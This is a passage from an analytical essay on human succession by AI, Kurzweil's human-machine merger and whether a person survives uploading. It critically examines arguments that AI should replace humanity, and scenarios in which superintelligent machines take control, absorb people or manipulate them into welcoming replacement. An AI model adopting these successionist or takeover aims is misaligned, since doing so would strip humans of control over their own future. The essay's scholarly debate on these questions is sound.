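Sutton concluded that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument, perhaps too quickly. The first step does not rule out a ban, because rival states can agree on a single prohibition without agreeing on how to run the world. The fourth has many exceptions among humans, since the most intelligent people seldom rule, although a much larger gap in intelligence might matter more. Succession to augmented humans would be a form of integration, which many people who dread replacement by machines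 might accept.

Sutton thinks the change is inevitable, but he gives separate reasons for welcoming it. One is that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and building intelligence would mean they had succeeded. He then takes "the point of view of the universe" and ranks the change with the formation of stars, planets and life. Until now, intelligent beings have come from replication, in which parents make children without knowing how intelligence works. The makers of designed minds would understand them and be able to change them.

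The appeal to the universe concerns what Chalmers calls objective value, and even by that measure a momentous change is not necessarily good. Sutton's claim about understanding is also doubtful. Patel worried about power passing quickly to "entities we don't fully understand". In 1993, Moravec predicted that the learning programs in his second-generation robots would interact in ways "far too entangled to anticipate accurately". If engineers get intelligence by training it, they are more like parents than Sutton allows.

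Sutton said that people can choose to see the machines as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel answered that kinship is a weak reason to hand over power, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would give power to a coming generation of Nazis because they were family. If people can see the machines either way, calling them offspring gives no reason to step aside. Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over the world, including who controls nuclear weapons, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present state of things is "pretty bad". Patel pointed out that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that a Russian unhappy with the tsar would have been wise to ask what kind of change it would bring.

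They agreed more about upbringing. Sutton warned against humans feeling entitled to always have things their way because they were here first, and he feared conflict if everyone tried to dictate the long-term future. Patel suggested that AI developers could follow the example of good parents, who teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm but do not plan their careers. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but he accepted the general idea and added that any change should be voluntary. That condition is hard to meet if succession is inevitable, as Sutton believes, because people who do not want it could at most decline to take part, like Moravec's pensioners until the wave reaches them.

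Daniel Faggella, the founder of the research firm Emerj according to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, sets a higher standard for an heir. He organised a symposium called "Worthy Successor". An extract from a *Wired* report, republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, gives his view that the "moral aim" of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" it to determine the future of life in humanity's place. *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, from his podcast The Trajectory, is part of a series of interviews about which posthuman minds "deserve to steer the future". Being made by humans is not enough to meet this standard. A system that seized control because its makers had got its goals wrong would not qualify as a worthy successor, and humanity might never build one that did.

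The standard is hard to apply because people would have to judge the wisdom of a mind far beyond their own, and a system that could steer them as easily as adults steer toddlers could also make them glad to be replaced. Moral superiority also doesn't give anyone a right to take another's place, just as a saint has no right to the neighbours' houses. A wise and kind machine might see no need to replace anybody.

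At another of Faggella's symposiums, at the New York Academy of Sciences, the former congressman Brad Carson said that AI could remain "just a tool for us". Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes the audience as successionists, who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it could become humanity's moral superior. The writer Sigal Samuel, a guest on the Vox podcast The Gray Area, argued that the movement borrows old religious ideas of salvation and transcendence. Moravec himself told Platt that his ideas about resurrection were not so different from those of early theologians. A forecast that resembles religious belief can still be correct, but if it also offers comfort, the resemblance is a reason to examine the evidence more closely.

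Suppose the successors really were wise and everyone gave way to them willingly and without pain. If extinction is bad only because of the deaths and coercion it involves, nothing bad would have happened. Someone who thinks the end of humanity would be a further loss would want to know whether the machines were conscious and whether their lives contained the things that made human lives worth having.

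Even answering yes to both questions might not be enough. *Alignment and Succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical designed forest with climbable trees, glowing mushrooms, no mosquitoes, and wolves that never attack people. The author would love such a forest but would not want it to replace all the natural ones. A person can value an existing thing for itself, and a better thing of the same type does not make up for losing it. A successionist could answer that there is room for both and offer humans a reserve. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) reports that Moravec mused about people ending up like animals in a nature preserve, or as pets. His scenario gives the idea little support, since the Exes convert the reserve along with everything else.

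## Kurzweil's merger of humans with machines

Moravec required people to leave Earth before they enlarged their minds without limit. Ray Kurzweil expects them to do so on Earth, by adding machinery to their brains until most of their thinking takes place in the machinery. This is what Chalmers calls integration, and Kurzweil treats it as the usual outcome. If he is right, people will become superintelligent themselves and will not have to compete with superintelligent machines or depend on their charity.

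Kurzweil is unusually specific about how and when humans will merge with machines. Both predictions depend on a theory of history that he has defended since the 1990s.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's theory starts from positive feedback. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that an evolutionary process uses the best methods from one stage to produce the next, so each stage tends to take less time than the one before. He counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution, with the same feedback. He adds that success attracts more money, which raises the growth rate itself.

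Progress with any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-curve. It is slow at first, then fast, then levels off as the method nears its limits. A new method then takes over. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, and found that integrated circuits were the fifth technology in the series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Speed per dollar doubled every three years up to 1950, every two years up to 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

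He also gives a small model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that

V = aW and dW/dt = bV.

Power is proportional to knowledge, and more power lets people add to their knowledge faster. Together these give dW/dt = abW, so both quantities grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, at a rate k, the result is

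W = W₀ · exp[(ab/k)(eᵏᵗ − 1)],

a "double exponential", in which the growth rate is itself growing. (The solution that Kurzweil prints has t² in the exponent and grows more slowly than this. The curve that he fits to his data is a true double exponential.)

Kurzweil's argument depends mostly on the first assumption. He calls it conservative, because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. But if later discoveries yielded less than earlier ones, so that computing power rose only with the square root of knowledge, then knowledge would grow with the square of time and computing power would rise in a straight line, even with all the feedback still in place. The dispute over Chalmers's proportionality thesis is about the same question. For hardware, the long record supports Kurzweil. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, puts the gain in computing at 20 quadrillion times over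 80 years, according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*. That is about 54 doublings, or one every 18 months.

Kurzweil extends the law from computing to progress in general, which is much harder to measure. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the rate of the year 2000 add up to 20,460 years of progress at that rate. This is the basis for his claim that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, though it isn't clear what a year of progress is.

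Kurzweil's evidence is a set of graphs of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, with ever shorter gaps between them. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) combines fifteen lists of milestones to show that the pattern does not depend on his own selection. However, the lists may all record recent events in finer detail than remote ones, and combining them would not remove this shared bias. The physicist Theodore Modis, who reduced the lists to the 28 clusters of events that Kurzweil reprints, thinks that growth of this kind eventually flattens out. Kurzweil also writes that technology is reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes explosive, but an exponential curve has no knee, and the point where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph.

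### Six epochs

Kurzweil places these milestones in a larger history in which information is stored in better and better forms. He divides this history into six epochs. In the first, the epoch of physics and chemistry, atoms and molecules hold the information. DNA holds it in the second, and the nervous systems of animals in the third. In the fourth, the epoch of technology, the designs of hardware and software hold it. Each epoch uses the products of the last. For example, brains developed through DNA, and humans then used their brains and thumbs to build machines.

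In Kurzweil's scheme, the Singularity begins with the fifth epoch, when the knowledge in human brains combines with machines' speed, capacity and ability to share information easily. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter and energy for computation until "the universe wakes up".

This last epoch closely resembles Moravec's expanding bubble of thinking matter, except that Kurzweil's expanding intelligence consists of people, or at least what they have become. This difference depends largely on whether humans really take part in the fifth epoch.

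### Machines in the capillaries

Kurzweil's proposed tool is the nanobot, a robot the size of a blood cell or smaller. In the 2001 essay he expected workable ones by about 2030. A person would swallow billions of them or have them injected, and they would travel through the capillaries to every part of the brain. Each would sit close to the connections between neurons, where it could detect a neuron firing, cause it to fire or stop it from firing. Kurzweil points out that electronics can already do this without touching the cell. Scientists at the Max Planck Institute had used "neuron transistors" to control the movements of a living leech from a computer.

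The nanobots would also communicate with one another by radio. When a neuron fired, a nanobot beside it could transmit a signal to a nanobot beside another neuron, so two neurons with no physical connection could act as if they had one. The network could also suppress existing connections and link the brain to nonbiological circuits. Kurzweil thought this would expand memory a trillionfold compared with an ordinary brain, which has roughly 100 trillion connections. He prefers nanobots to surgical implants because nanobots could reach the whole brain and leave on command.

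The nanobots would also create virtual reality by replacing the signals from the eyes, ears and skin, and intercepting commands to the muscles so that only a virtual body moved. They could trigger emotions too, which makes the technology more attractive as entertainment but more worrying as part of a mind, because they could produce feelings nobody had requested. Kurzweil asks who would control the nanobots, and warns that governments, extremists or a clever individual could use them to monitor or even control people's thoughts.

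### What he promised for 2029 and 2045

The date 2029 comes from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *Ray Kurzweil*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalls predicting in the book that computers would pass the Turing test in 2029, meaning that a judge could not tell them from humans in conversation. The book's schedule for the merger was much looser. It has people using neural implants by 2029, but its chapter on 2099 describes human thinking as still "merging" with that of machines.

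The 2005 book introduced 2045 as the date of the Singularity. Kurzweil wrote that the machine intelligence created in that year alone would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) also quotes him as saying that by 2045 "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines. In a passage of the 2024 book quoted by The New Republic, he predicts more modestly that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045".

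The figure of a billion times all human intelligence refers to newly built machines and doesn't show how much of that intelligence any person could use, while the other two figures describe human minds after merging. Between those two, the predicted expansion fell by a factor of perhaps a hundred, but the date stayed the same. In a lecture at MIT in October 2025, Kurzweil again gave 2045 as the date, with a millionfold expansion, and again predicted that tiny robots would travel through the capillaries in the 2030s.

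Kurzweil's timetable has changed less than his view of where the added circuitry will be. His earlier books put much of it inside the head, in implants and nanobots. In 2024 he writes of extending the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles language and reasoning, "into the cloud", with nanobots linking the brain to computers elsewhere. The size of the skull would no longer be a limit, but those computers would presumably have owners. The New Republic criticizes Kurzweil for showing little suspicion of the states and companies that would pay for the technology. An owner who could switch off most of a person's mind would have a kind of power that no employer or government has now.

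### How much of the mind would be human

Kurzweil says the machine part of a brain "will ultimately predominate", because its power would at least double every year while the capacity of biological intelligence is practically fixed. He does not dwell on how quickly this would happen. If the two parts start equal and the machine part doubles once a year, the biological share of the whole after n years is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ).

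| Years after the parts are equal | Biological share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% |

If the machinery added to someone's brain matched it in 2035 and then doubled in capacity every year, it would do 99.9% of their thinking by 2045. Kurzweil's figures of a millionfold and a billionfold increase imply an even larger share. They require about 20 and 30 doublings, so if the machinery matched the brain in 2030, it would have to double every nine months or every six months to reach them by 2045. In a mind expanded a millionfold, the brain would contribute one millionth of the thinking, equivalent to about half a minute per year.

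The biological brain could do a small share of a merged person's computing and still control the whole, just as a driver controls a car while supplying almost none of the energy that moves it. The strongest argument for calling the result a partnership is that a merged person might be built like Moravec's corporate minds, with the old brain setting the aims and the machinery carrying them out.

The speed of the machine part and its influence on the brain both count against Kurzweil's design. By his figures, signals travel at least three million times faster in machines than in the brain. In the second or so that a person takes to form an intention, the machine part could do what would take the brain a month. The biological brain could give only general instructions, and the machine part would decide what they meant. Nanobots that can suppress neurons and set off emotions could also change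 the aims they were supposed to serve, which would reduce the person's control over them.

Kurzweil's 1999 book illustrates such a merger through a fictional woman, Molly, who talks with her author at points over the coming century. By 2099 she has joined her mind with that of George, an artificial intelligence who had been her companion. The author asks whether this was like the female spider devouring the little male. Molly answers that George was the big spider, with a mind perhaps like "a big solar system". She says she has kept her old personality because it has "a lot of sentimental value" to her, which is an odd reason to give if she is still in charge.

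Kurzweil's main answer is that the machine part is human too, so the question assumes a false contrast. In the 2001 essay he writes that nonbiological intelligence "should still be considered human" because it comes entirely from a civilisation of humans and machines. In 2005 he adds that humans are human because they always try to reach beyond their present limits, so on this view a person who becomes 99.9% machine has done something typically human.

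The trouble with the argument from origin is that it covers too much. Moravec's ex-companies also descend from human civilisation, and they eat the solar system. If descent is enough, then an artificial intelligence with no connection to anyone's brain is human as well, and nobody needs to merge for humanity to continue. Kurzweil seems to accept this. He asks what difference there is between a human brain enhanced a trillionfold and a computer designed from brain scans and then extended a trillionfold. He means that both are human, but a reader could as easily conclude that the first person has been replaced. (Whether anyone survives such a change is a separate problem from how much of them is machine.)

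His answer also relied on his prediction that people would build intelligent machines largely by copying the design of the brain, region by region, so that the machines would inherit it. Today's leading systems use networks loosely inspired by neurons, but engineers train them on vast amounts of text and other data. These systems have inherited a great deal from humans, though mostly from what people wrote down.

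I expect most people would care less about whether they were still called "human" than about whether they still had a say. In Kurzweil's account, the biological part of a merged person has no protection except the goodwill of the nonbiological part.

### Mostly Original Substrate Humans

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, some people in 2099 have still not merged with machines. Others call them MOSHs, for "Mostly Original Substrate Humans", where the substrate is the material a mind runs on. Software-based humans vastly outnumber those who still use neurons, most of whom have implants. People without implants cannot meaningfully take part in conversations with people who have them.

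Molly is composing a symphony at frequencies and a tempo that MOSHs can't hear or follow. There is also a genre of art that MOSHs can understand, but when Kurzweil asks whether she plays such music to them, she calls it "an interesting idea", as though it had not occurred to her. The scene is a joke, but it suggests that everyone else might stop thinking about MOSHs without wishing them harm.

The law is slower to change. In the book's version of 2029, officials preparing a census cannot agree on who counts as a person. Minds can merge and split, so it is politically necessary to require that a person have at least some original neurons. George has invented something but needs Molly as his legally responsible agent, and artificial magistrates make most court decisions while officially acting for human judges. For a time, people with biological neurons have legal standing out of proportion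 to what they contribute. By 2099 the basic rights of machine intelligences are settled, and having neurons no longer brings this advantage.

Kurzweil still expects MOSHs to live well. In his 2005 book he writes that superhuman intelligences will seem like "devoted servants" to unenhanced people, and that looking after these people will take only a trivial part of the machines' powers. He argues that the machines will belong to the same civilisation as their makers and will revere their biological heritage, and that preserving this heritage takes few resources, since the whole biosphere amounts to less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system.

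The argument that caring for humans would take little of the machines' resources has the same gap as Moravec's case for keeping humanity as a simulation. The machines could easily be kind, but they would also have to want to be. The fate of unenhanced humans therefore depends on whether the machines revere them. In the dialogue that ends the book's first chapter, an earlier Molly replies that she will be a "revered pet". When Kurzweil compares the care of unenhanced humans to the preservation of the rainforest, she says that this is just what she was afraid of.

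Kurzweil wrote those objections himself and left them largely unanswered. He expects goodwill from the machines because they will develop within human society and reflect its values. But those values may not protect the MOSHs, since people value the rainforest too and have cut down much of it. Moravec at least gave his pensioners votes, taxes and laws built into the machines, while Kurzweil's MOSHs have no comparable institution. Molly notices that there will be "a lot of pressure to go over to the other side", and as others join the merger, the MOSHs become a smaller minority who understand less and less of what is going on around them.

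### Brain implants in 2025 and 2026

No one has built the kind of nanobot Kurzweil describes. The nearest working technology is the brain-computer interface, in which electrodes pick up signals from neurons and a program translates them into commands.

Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, first implanted its device in a person in January 2024. The device has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a robot inserts into the part of the cortex that controls movement. The company counted 12 recipients in September 2025 and 21 trial participants in January 2026, most of whom have paralysis and use the implant to operate a computer. The first recipient reached 8 bits per second when moving a cursor to a target, well below the 100 that Vinge mentioned in 1993.

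In 2023 a team at Stanford decoded the attempted speech of a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly and reached 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in normal conversation. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported decoding a paralysed man's attempted speech with about 97% accuracy, using 256 electrodes.

These devices restore abilities that most people already have, and they are somewhat slower than an unimpaired person. They mainly read from the brain, whereas a merger would also need devices that write to it precisely enough to deliver a thought. At present, stimulation produces sensations such as flashes of light or touch.

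Kurzweil puts the number of neurons in a brain at 100 billion, so Neuralink's device has roughly one electrode for every 100 million neurons. Reaching one channel per neuron would take about 27 more doublings. If the number of channels doubled every year from 2024, engineers would reach that goal around 2050. But in 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled only about every seven years. At that rate, 27 doublings would take nearly two centuries.

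That may be too strict a test, because the two halves of the brain form one mind with far fewer links, about 200 million fibres. Matching that number would take about 18 doublings from 1,024, which would require more than a century at the historical rate but could happen by the early 2040s if the number doubled every year. Kurzweil's date is therefore conceivable on some assumptions, but it requires this branch of engineering to progress as quickly as computer chips did, and surgery and clinical trials have not so far progressed that quickly.

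Methods that don't push electrodes into brain tissue might avoid the problem. Merge Labs, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, aims to communicate with neurons through molecules and ultrasound. It announced $252 million in funding in January 2026, some of it from OpenAI, and launched as a research laboratory without a finished device. Nanobots would avoid electrodes too, but the neuroscientist David Linden has objected that the spaces in the brain are too small for them to move through. He also thinks that Kurzweil confuses collecting data about the brain with understanding it, and that understanding grows much more slowly.

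### If the machines arrive first

By Kurzweil's own timeline, machines reach human-level intelligence in 2029, but the merger is not complete until 2045. For those 16 years, people would be at most partly merged with machines that were already at or above the human level. If an intelligence explosion follows soon after machines reach that level, as Good expected, they would have ample time to become superintelligent on their own.

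On Kurzweil's theory, even if the merger at first lagged behind machine intelligence, it would catch up, because better machines would speed up every other technology, including the nanobots. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than scientists today and thinking a thousand times faster, who do a thousand years of work in a year. Experiments and medical trials would still cause delays, but superhuman designers could presumably shorten them considerably.

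The difficulty is that these scientists have "primarily nonbiological brains". If they are people who have already merged, the reply is circular, because the merger is what it is meant to explain. If they are machines, then machines that could manage without people would develop the means of merging and decide whether humans may use them. This would still be integration if the machines agreed, but the outcome would depend on what they valued, as it does in the scenarios where humans never merge. For the merger to protect people from superintelligent machines, it would have to happen before such machines were built, or at least keep pace with their development, and brain implants in 2026 are far behind AI.

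Altman took up the same race in his 2017 essay "The Merge". He thought a merger was probably the best outcome for humanity, because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. Otherwise, he thought, humans would serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed. He wrote that the merger had already begun without nanobots, through phones that direct people's attention and social media that shape how they feel, and that it might take the form of electrodes in the brain or simply a close friendship with a chatbot.

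Defined this broadly, the merger is much easier to achieve, and it could well keep up with the machines. But a person whose best friend is a superintelligent chatbot has not become superintelligent. They are still two separate beings, and the chatbot is far more capable. Chalmers would call the person's position inferiority.

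## Whether a person survives merging or uploading

Merging with machines or uploading benefits people alive now only if they survive the process. After an operation to make patients superintelligent, the resulting beings might remember the patients' childhoods and thank the surgeon, even if every patient had died during the operation.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, distinguishes two ways a person could fail to survive uploading. The resulting system might not be conscious, or it might be conscious but be someone else.

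Whether a person survives uploading may depend on the method. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, slice it, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load the record into a computer model. In gradual uploading, a tiny device attaches itself to a neuron, learns to simulate it, takes its place and moves on to the next. Nondestructive uploading would need a scanner that could record individual synapses in a living brain, and Chalmers saw no prospect of one soon. Many people expect destructive uploading to become feasible first, but Chalmers trusted gradual uploading most.

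### Whether the result would be conscious

Biological theorists hold that only living tissue can be conscious. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on causal organisation, so a silicon system could be conscious if its parts affected one another in the right way.

John Searle's "Chinese Room" is the best-known argument against conscious computers. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to hand out in reply to those he receives. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese, and he thinks a computer running a program is in the same position. Chalmers replies to such doubts that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but that the same is true of neurons. Both sides can appeal to intuition, and it does not settle the question.

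Chalmers tried to break the deadlock with a thought experiment about replacing neurons. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he imagines himself at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, watching players in bright red and yellow. He supposes that Robot, a silicon duplicate of him, has exactly the same organisation but no experience. Chips then replace his neurons one by one until none are left. Each chip turns the same inputs into the same outputs as the neuron it replaces, so his behaviour never changes. The series starts with Chalmers and ends with Robot, so if Robot has no experience, experience must have disappeared somewhere along the way.

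If chips replaced a person's neurons one by one, consciousness might vanish all at once. Replacing a single neuron would then end a vivid experience of a basketball game, and someone could turn the person's whole field of experience on and off by switching between that neuron and its chip. Chalmers says that no known law of nature contains a jump of this kind.

Experience might instead fade. In that case Joe, Chalmers's name for the person halfway along the series, sees a tepid pink and hears a distant rumble, but exclaims about the bright red uniforms and complains of the noise and his headache. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe of a conscious being whose mind is working normally. The remaining possibility is that experience stays the same throughout the series, which would make Robot conscious too. Chalmers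 offers this as an argument about plausibility, not a proof.

If Chalmers is right, a good enough simulation of a conscious brain is itself conscious. He thinks simulating consciousness is like simulating a computer, which produces a real computer, and unlike simulating a rainstorm, which makes nothing wet.

The argument depends on the chips being able to do what neurons do. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected that neurons constantly adapt, unlike fixed components. Chalmers answered that engineers would then also have to simulate the biochemistry behind the adaptation, which is more work of the same kind and may take centuries. It is also possible that no non-biological part could do everything a neuron does. That would not refute his principle, which applies only to a perfect duplicate, but the principle would not help anyone hoping to become one.

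Joe's testimony is not evidence either way, because the set-up guarantees that he will say he is fine. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, compares a patient in Joe's position to someone with Alzheimer's disease whose electronic assistant supplies every forgotten name. People with Alzheimer's learn of their losses when they fail at something, but Joe would never fail at anything, so he could not discover a loss that way. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends with partly silicon brains, few will seriously doubt that those friends are conscious. He is probably right about what people would believe, but a biological theorist expects the friends to behave the same way even if they are not conscious.

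The philosopher Ned Block disputes the claim that Joe's mind is working normally. Joe's introspection fails completely, which looks like a malfunction. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because his organisation matches that of a healthy person, but this assumes that organisation is all that matters, which is the point in dispute. Anton syndrome, in which blind people insist that they can see, is something like a precedent.

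*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) gives the biological theorist a more thorough reply. Suppose that seeing the game is a certain pattern of activity across the whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that is replaced bit by bit with gold. At some stage there is no fact about whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, though there is certainly no bronze of anybody else. Likewise, at some stage there is no fact about whether Joe still has the original vivid experience, though he certainly doesn't have a paler one. So no conscious person is badly wrong about how vivid their experience is, and there is no particular neuron whose replacement definitely ends the experience.

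This reply depends on two assumptions. The first is that consciousness has borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. Mogensen answers that humans evolved from single cells by small steps, and that a sharp first moment of consciousness along the way seems incredible. The second is that conscious experience depends on the pattern as a whole. Otherwise a surgeon could replace only the neurons that handle vision and produce a person who hears normally, sees nothing and doesn't notice, which would bring back Chalmers's problem. Mogensen defends both assumptions as reasonable but accepts that they are controversial.

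Mogensen aims only to block the argument, and he leaves open whether silicon minds are conscious. But his reply makes gradual uploading look more dangerous than Chalmers allows. On his account, if something went wrong, there might be no stage at which the patient could tell. The patient would then not know to stop, and being able to stop is why going slowly seems safe.

Chalmers's replacement argument also does not fully cover Kurzweil's merger, because it concerns exact duplicates and nobody would merge in order to become one. Agar wonders whether consciousness has a speed limit, since the fastest things a brain does, such as working out where a tennis ball will land, happen unconsciously. This is speculation, and a functionalist could reply that a mind running uniformly faster keeps its organisation. But a mind that someone has redesigned and enlarged a millionfold does not keep its organisation,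 so the replacement argument does not directly apply to it.

### Whether it would be the same person

Even if the upload is conscious, it could be someone else. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organisation and so, on Chalmers's view, the same kind of experiences. But if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. Having the same organisation is therefore not enough to be the same person.

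The case against uploading starts from the method that leaves the brain alone. Suppose that a machine scans Dave yesterday and starts up a digital copy, DigiDave, while the original, BioDave, walks out of the laboratory. BioDave will naturally keep Dave's house and friends, because he is Dave. The argument is then short:

1. If the original brain survives, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain survives, he is not Dave when the process destroys it.
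3. So when the process destroys the brain, DigiDave is not Dave, and Dave is dead.

One reply rejects the second step. On a "closest continuer" theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, which is BioDave if he exists and DigiDave otherwise. But whether DigiDave is Dave then depends on what happens to a body in another room, which many people find hard to accept. Someone could instead reject the first step and say that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave lives. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, so both would be Dave and therefore the same person, even though they now have different bodies and thoughts.

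The philosopher Susan Schneider illustrates the same problem with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* in an extract that Nautilus published from her 2019 book *Artificial You*. In the novel, Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to move his mind into an android. He lies in the scanner looking forward to his new life. When the doctor tells him he can come out, he finds that he is still in his old body with the tumour, while an android somewhere else is free of it.

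Schneider argues against the view that a person is a pattern, which she attributes to Kurzweil and many others who want to enhance humans. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the atoms in his body keep changing, so he must be something like the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. If having Jake's pattern is enough to be Jake, then Jake and the android are both Jake, and so is any later copy. Schneider calls this the reduplication problem and concludes that having the same pattern cannot be enough.

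Kurzweil had raised this difficulty himself in Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002). He reasoned that gradual replacement would be the end of him, just as copying him and destroying the original would, because both leave a new person and no old one. But his body already replaces its own matter all the time, and he asked whether someone who merely seems a lot like him is constantly taking his place. He gives a firmer answer in *This is your brain on neural implants*, where he says that a person is a pattern that changes slowly and has continuity, and that machine parts will not break that continuity any more than replacing cells does.

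The comparison with cells supports the view that a person can survive the slow replacement of parts with equivalent ones. It gives much less support to survival through Kurzweil's merger, in which the machine part soon does nearly all the thinking. If a person is a slowly changing pattern, such a fast, large change seems to threaten the person's survival, whatever the new parts are made of.

Schneider suggests that the pattern view should also require a person to follow a continuous path through space and time. Jake walks from the scanner to a spaceship and retires to the moon, while the android begins somewhere else, so by that test the man on the moon is the real Jake. This requirement would ruin the company's business, because uploading by scan would either kill the customer or leave the customer behind, and in both cases someone else would get the new life.

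She and Joseph Corabi pressed this point in a commentary on Chalmers's original article. They argued that a person who is in Australia at one moment and, as an upload, in the United States at the next has jumped between places in a way that objects do not. Chalmers replied that some objects do jump. A university can move to another town by decree without passing through the places in between, and a database can vanish from one computer and reappear on another. These examples show that not all objects need a continuous path, but they may not reassure a patient, because a university exists largely by agreement and few patients would want their survival to depend on that.

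Chalmers's answer about gradual uploading is stronger. Corabi and Schneider thought that gradual uploading must also include a dramatic moment when the computer assembles the data and a new being appears. Chalmers describes a process with no such moment. The brain goes from wholly biological to 99% biological, then 98%, and the new parts work with the old ones throughout, so if the person changes place at all, it happens one neuron at a time.

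The opposing argument is based on a thought experiment in which surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. The person after one month is called Dave₁, the person after two months Dave₂, and so on.

1. Each Dave is the same person as the Dave of the month before.
2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
3. So Dave, now entirely silicon, has survived.

Someone who denies that Dave survives must say that one month's replacement killed him. If 1% of the brain seems like a lot to replace at once, the surgeons can replace one neuron at a time. The critic must then say that losing a single neuron can kill a person, although people lose neurons all the time. The critic could say instead that Dave survives to a slightly lesser degree each month and so dies gradually. Chalmers objects that this would make it an open question whether the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain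 is killing everyone.

He then speeds the process up. If Dave survives replacement over years, it is hard to see why he would not survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. At the extreme, the surgeons replace the whole brain at once. This is destructive uploading, which Dave does not survive according to the argument from BioDave.

The two arguments contradict each other, so at least one has a false premise. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best defence is that the intermediate stages matter, just as a ship stays the same ship if its owners replace its planks one by one, but a replica built from scratch is a different ship. He leans towards optimism and says he would gladly accept gradual uploading, but he would hesitate before destructive uploading. In Moravec's scenario, the Exes copy and absorb people as they sweep over the Earth, and those people could not choose the method.

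Philosophers as a group were also divided. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a teleporter that destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter. 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% that the traveller dies. Surviving an upload would require more than surviving teleportation, since uploading also changes the kind of material a person is made of.

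Chalmers is also optimistic about enhancement. He thinks the original person survives if engineers overhaul a mind one component at a time and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the last. Schneider warns that after too many changes the one who remains "may not even be you". Small changes can add up to a change of any size, so the reasoning that Dave survives the move to silicon would also imply that he survives becoming a being with none of his memories or concerns. Kurzweil's Molly, who keeps her old personality for sentimental reasons, may have changed almost that much.

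### Whether identity is what matters

Derek Parfit, whose 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* shaped most of this debate, considered a patient whose two brain hemispheres are transplanted into different bodies, where each functions well. The patient can't be identical to both of the resulting people, since they are two. But if only one transplant had worked, most people would say that the patient had survived, and it would be strange if the patient died because the other worked too. Parfit concluded that the patient is psychologically continuous with both people, and that this relation, which he called R, is what matters, with or without identity.

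Parfit did not write about uploading, but his view applies easily to it. On that view, Dave would have what matters in survival in both BioDave and DigiDave, even though he is strictly identical to at most one of them. Chalmers considers this the optimist's best reply to the duplication argument. It does not settle which of them would own Dave's house, and it offers little comfort to Jake Sullivan, who still has the tumour.

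The philosopher Barry Dainton holds that survival depends on an unbroken stream of consciousness, or at least the potential for one. On his view, gradual uploading would preserve the stream but destructive uploading would not. In his reply to the commentators, Chalmers agrees that continuity is important but doubts that it fully settles whether a person survives. He distinguishes a deep kind of survival, which depends on a basic fact, unexplained by any other facts, about whether the same self is still present. People ordinarily assume that they survive in this deep sense, but he suspects that nobody does, even from one day to the next.

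He thinks Parfit's position is hard to hold without it. People care about memory and continuity because they take them as signs that the same self persists. If there is no such self, memory and continuity are not signs of anything, and special concern for one's own future has no rational basis. The psychologist Susan Blackmore accepts this conclusion. Chalmers leans towards it but admits that he finds the concern impossible to give up. He adds that if people came to care about their future uploads as they do about their future biological selves, uploading would be no worse than ordinary survival.

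That would reassure anyone afraid of uploading, but it weakens the case for doing it. Chalmers ranked integration first on grounds of self-interest. If concern for one's own future has no rational basis, a person has no special reason to prefer that their own upload flourishes rather than some other mind, which is much closer to the successionists' view.

### Agar's wager

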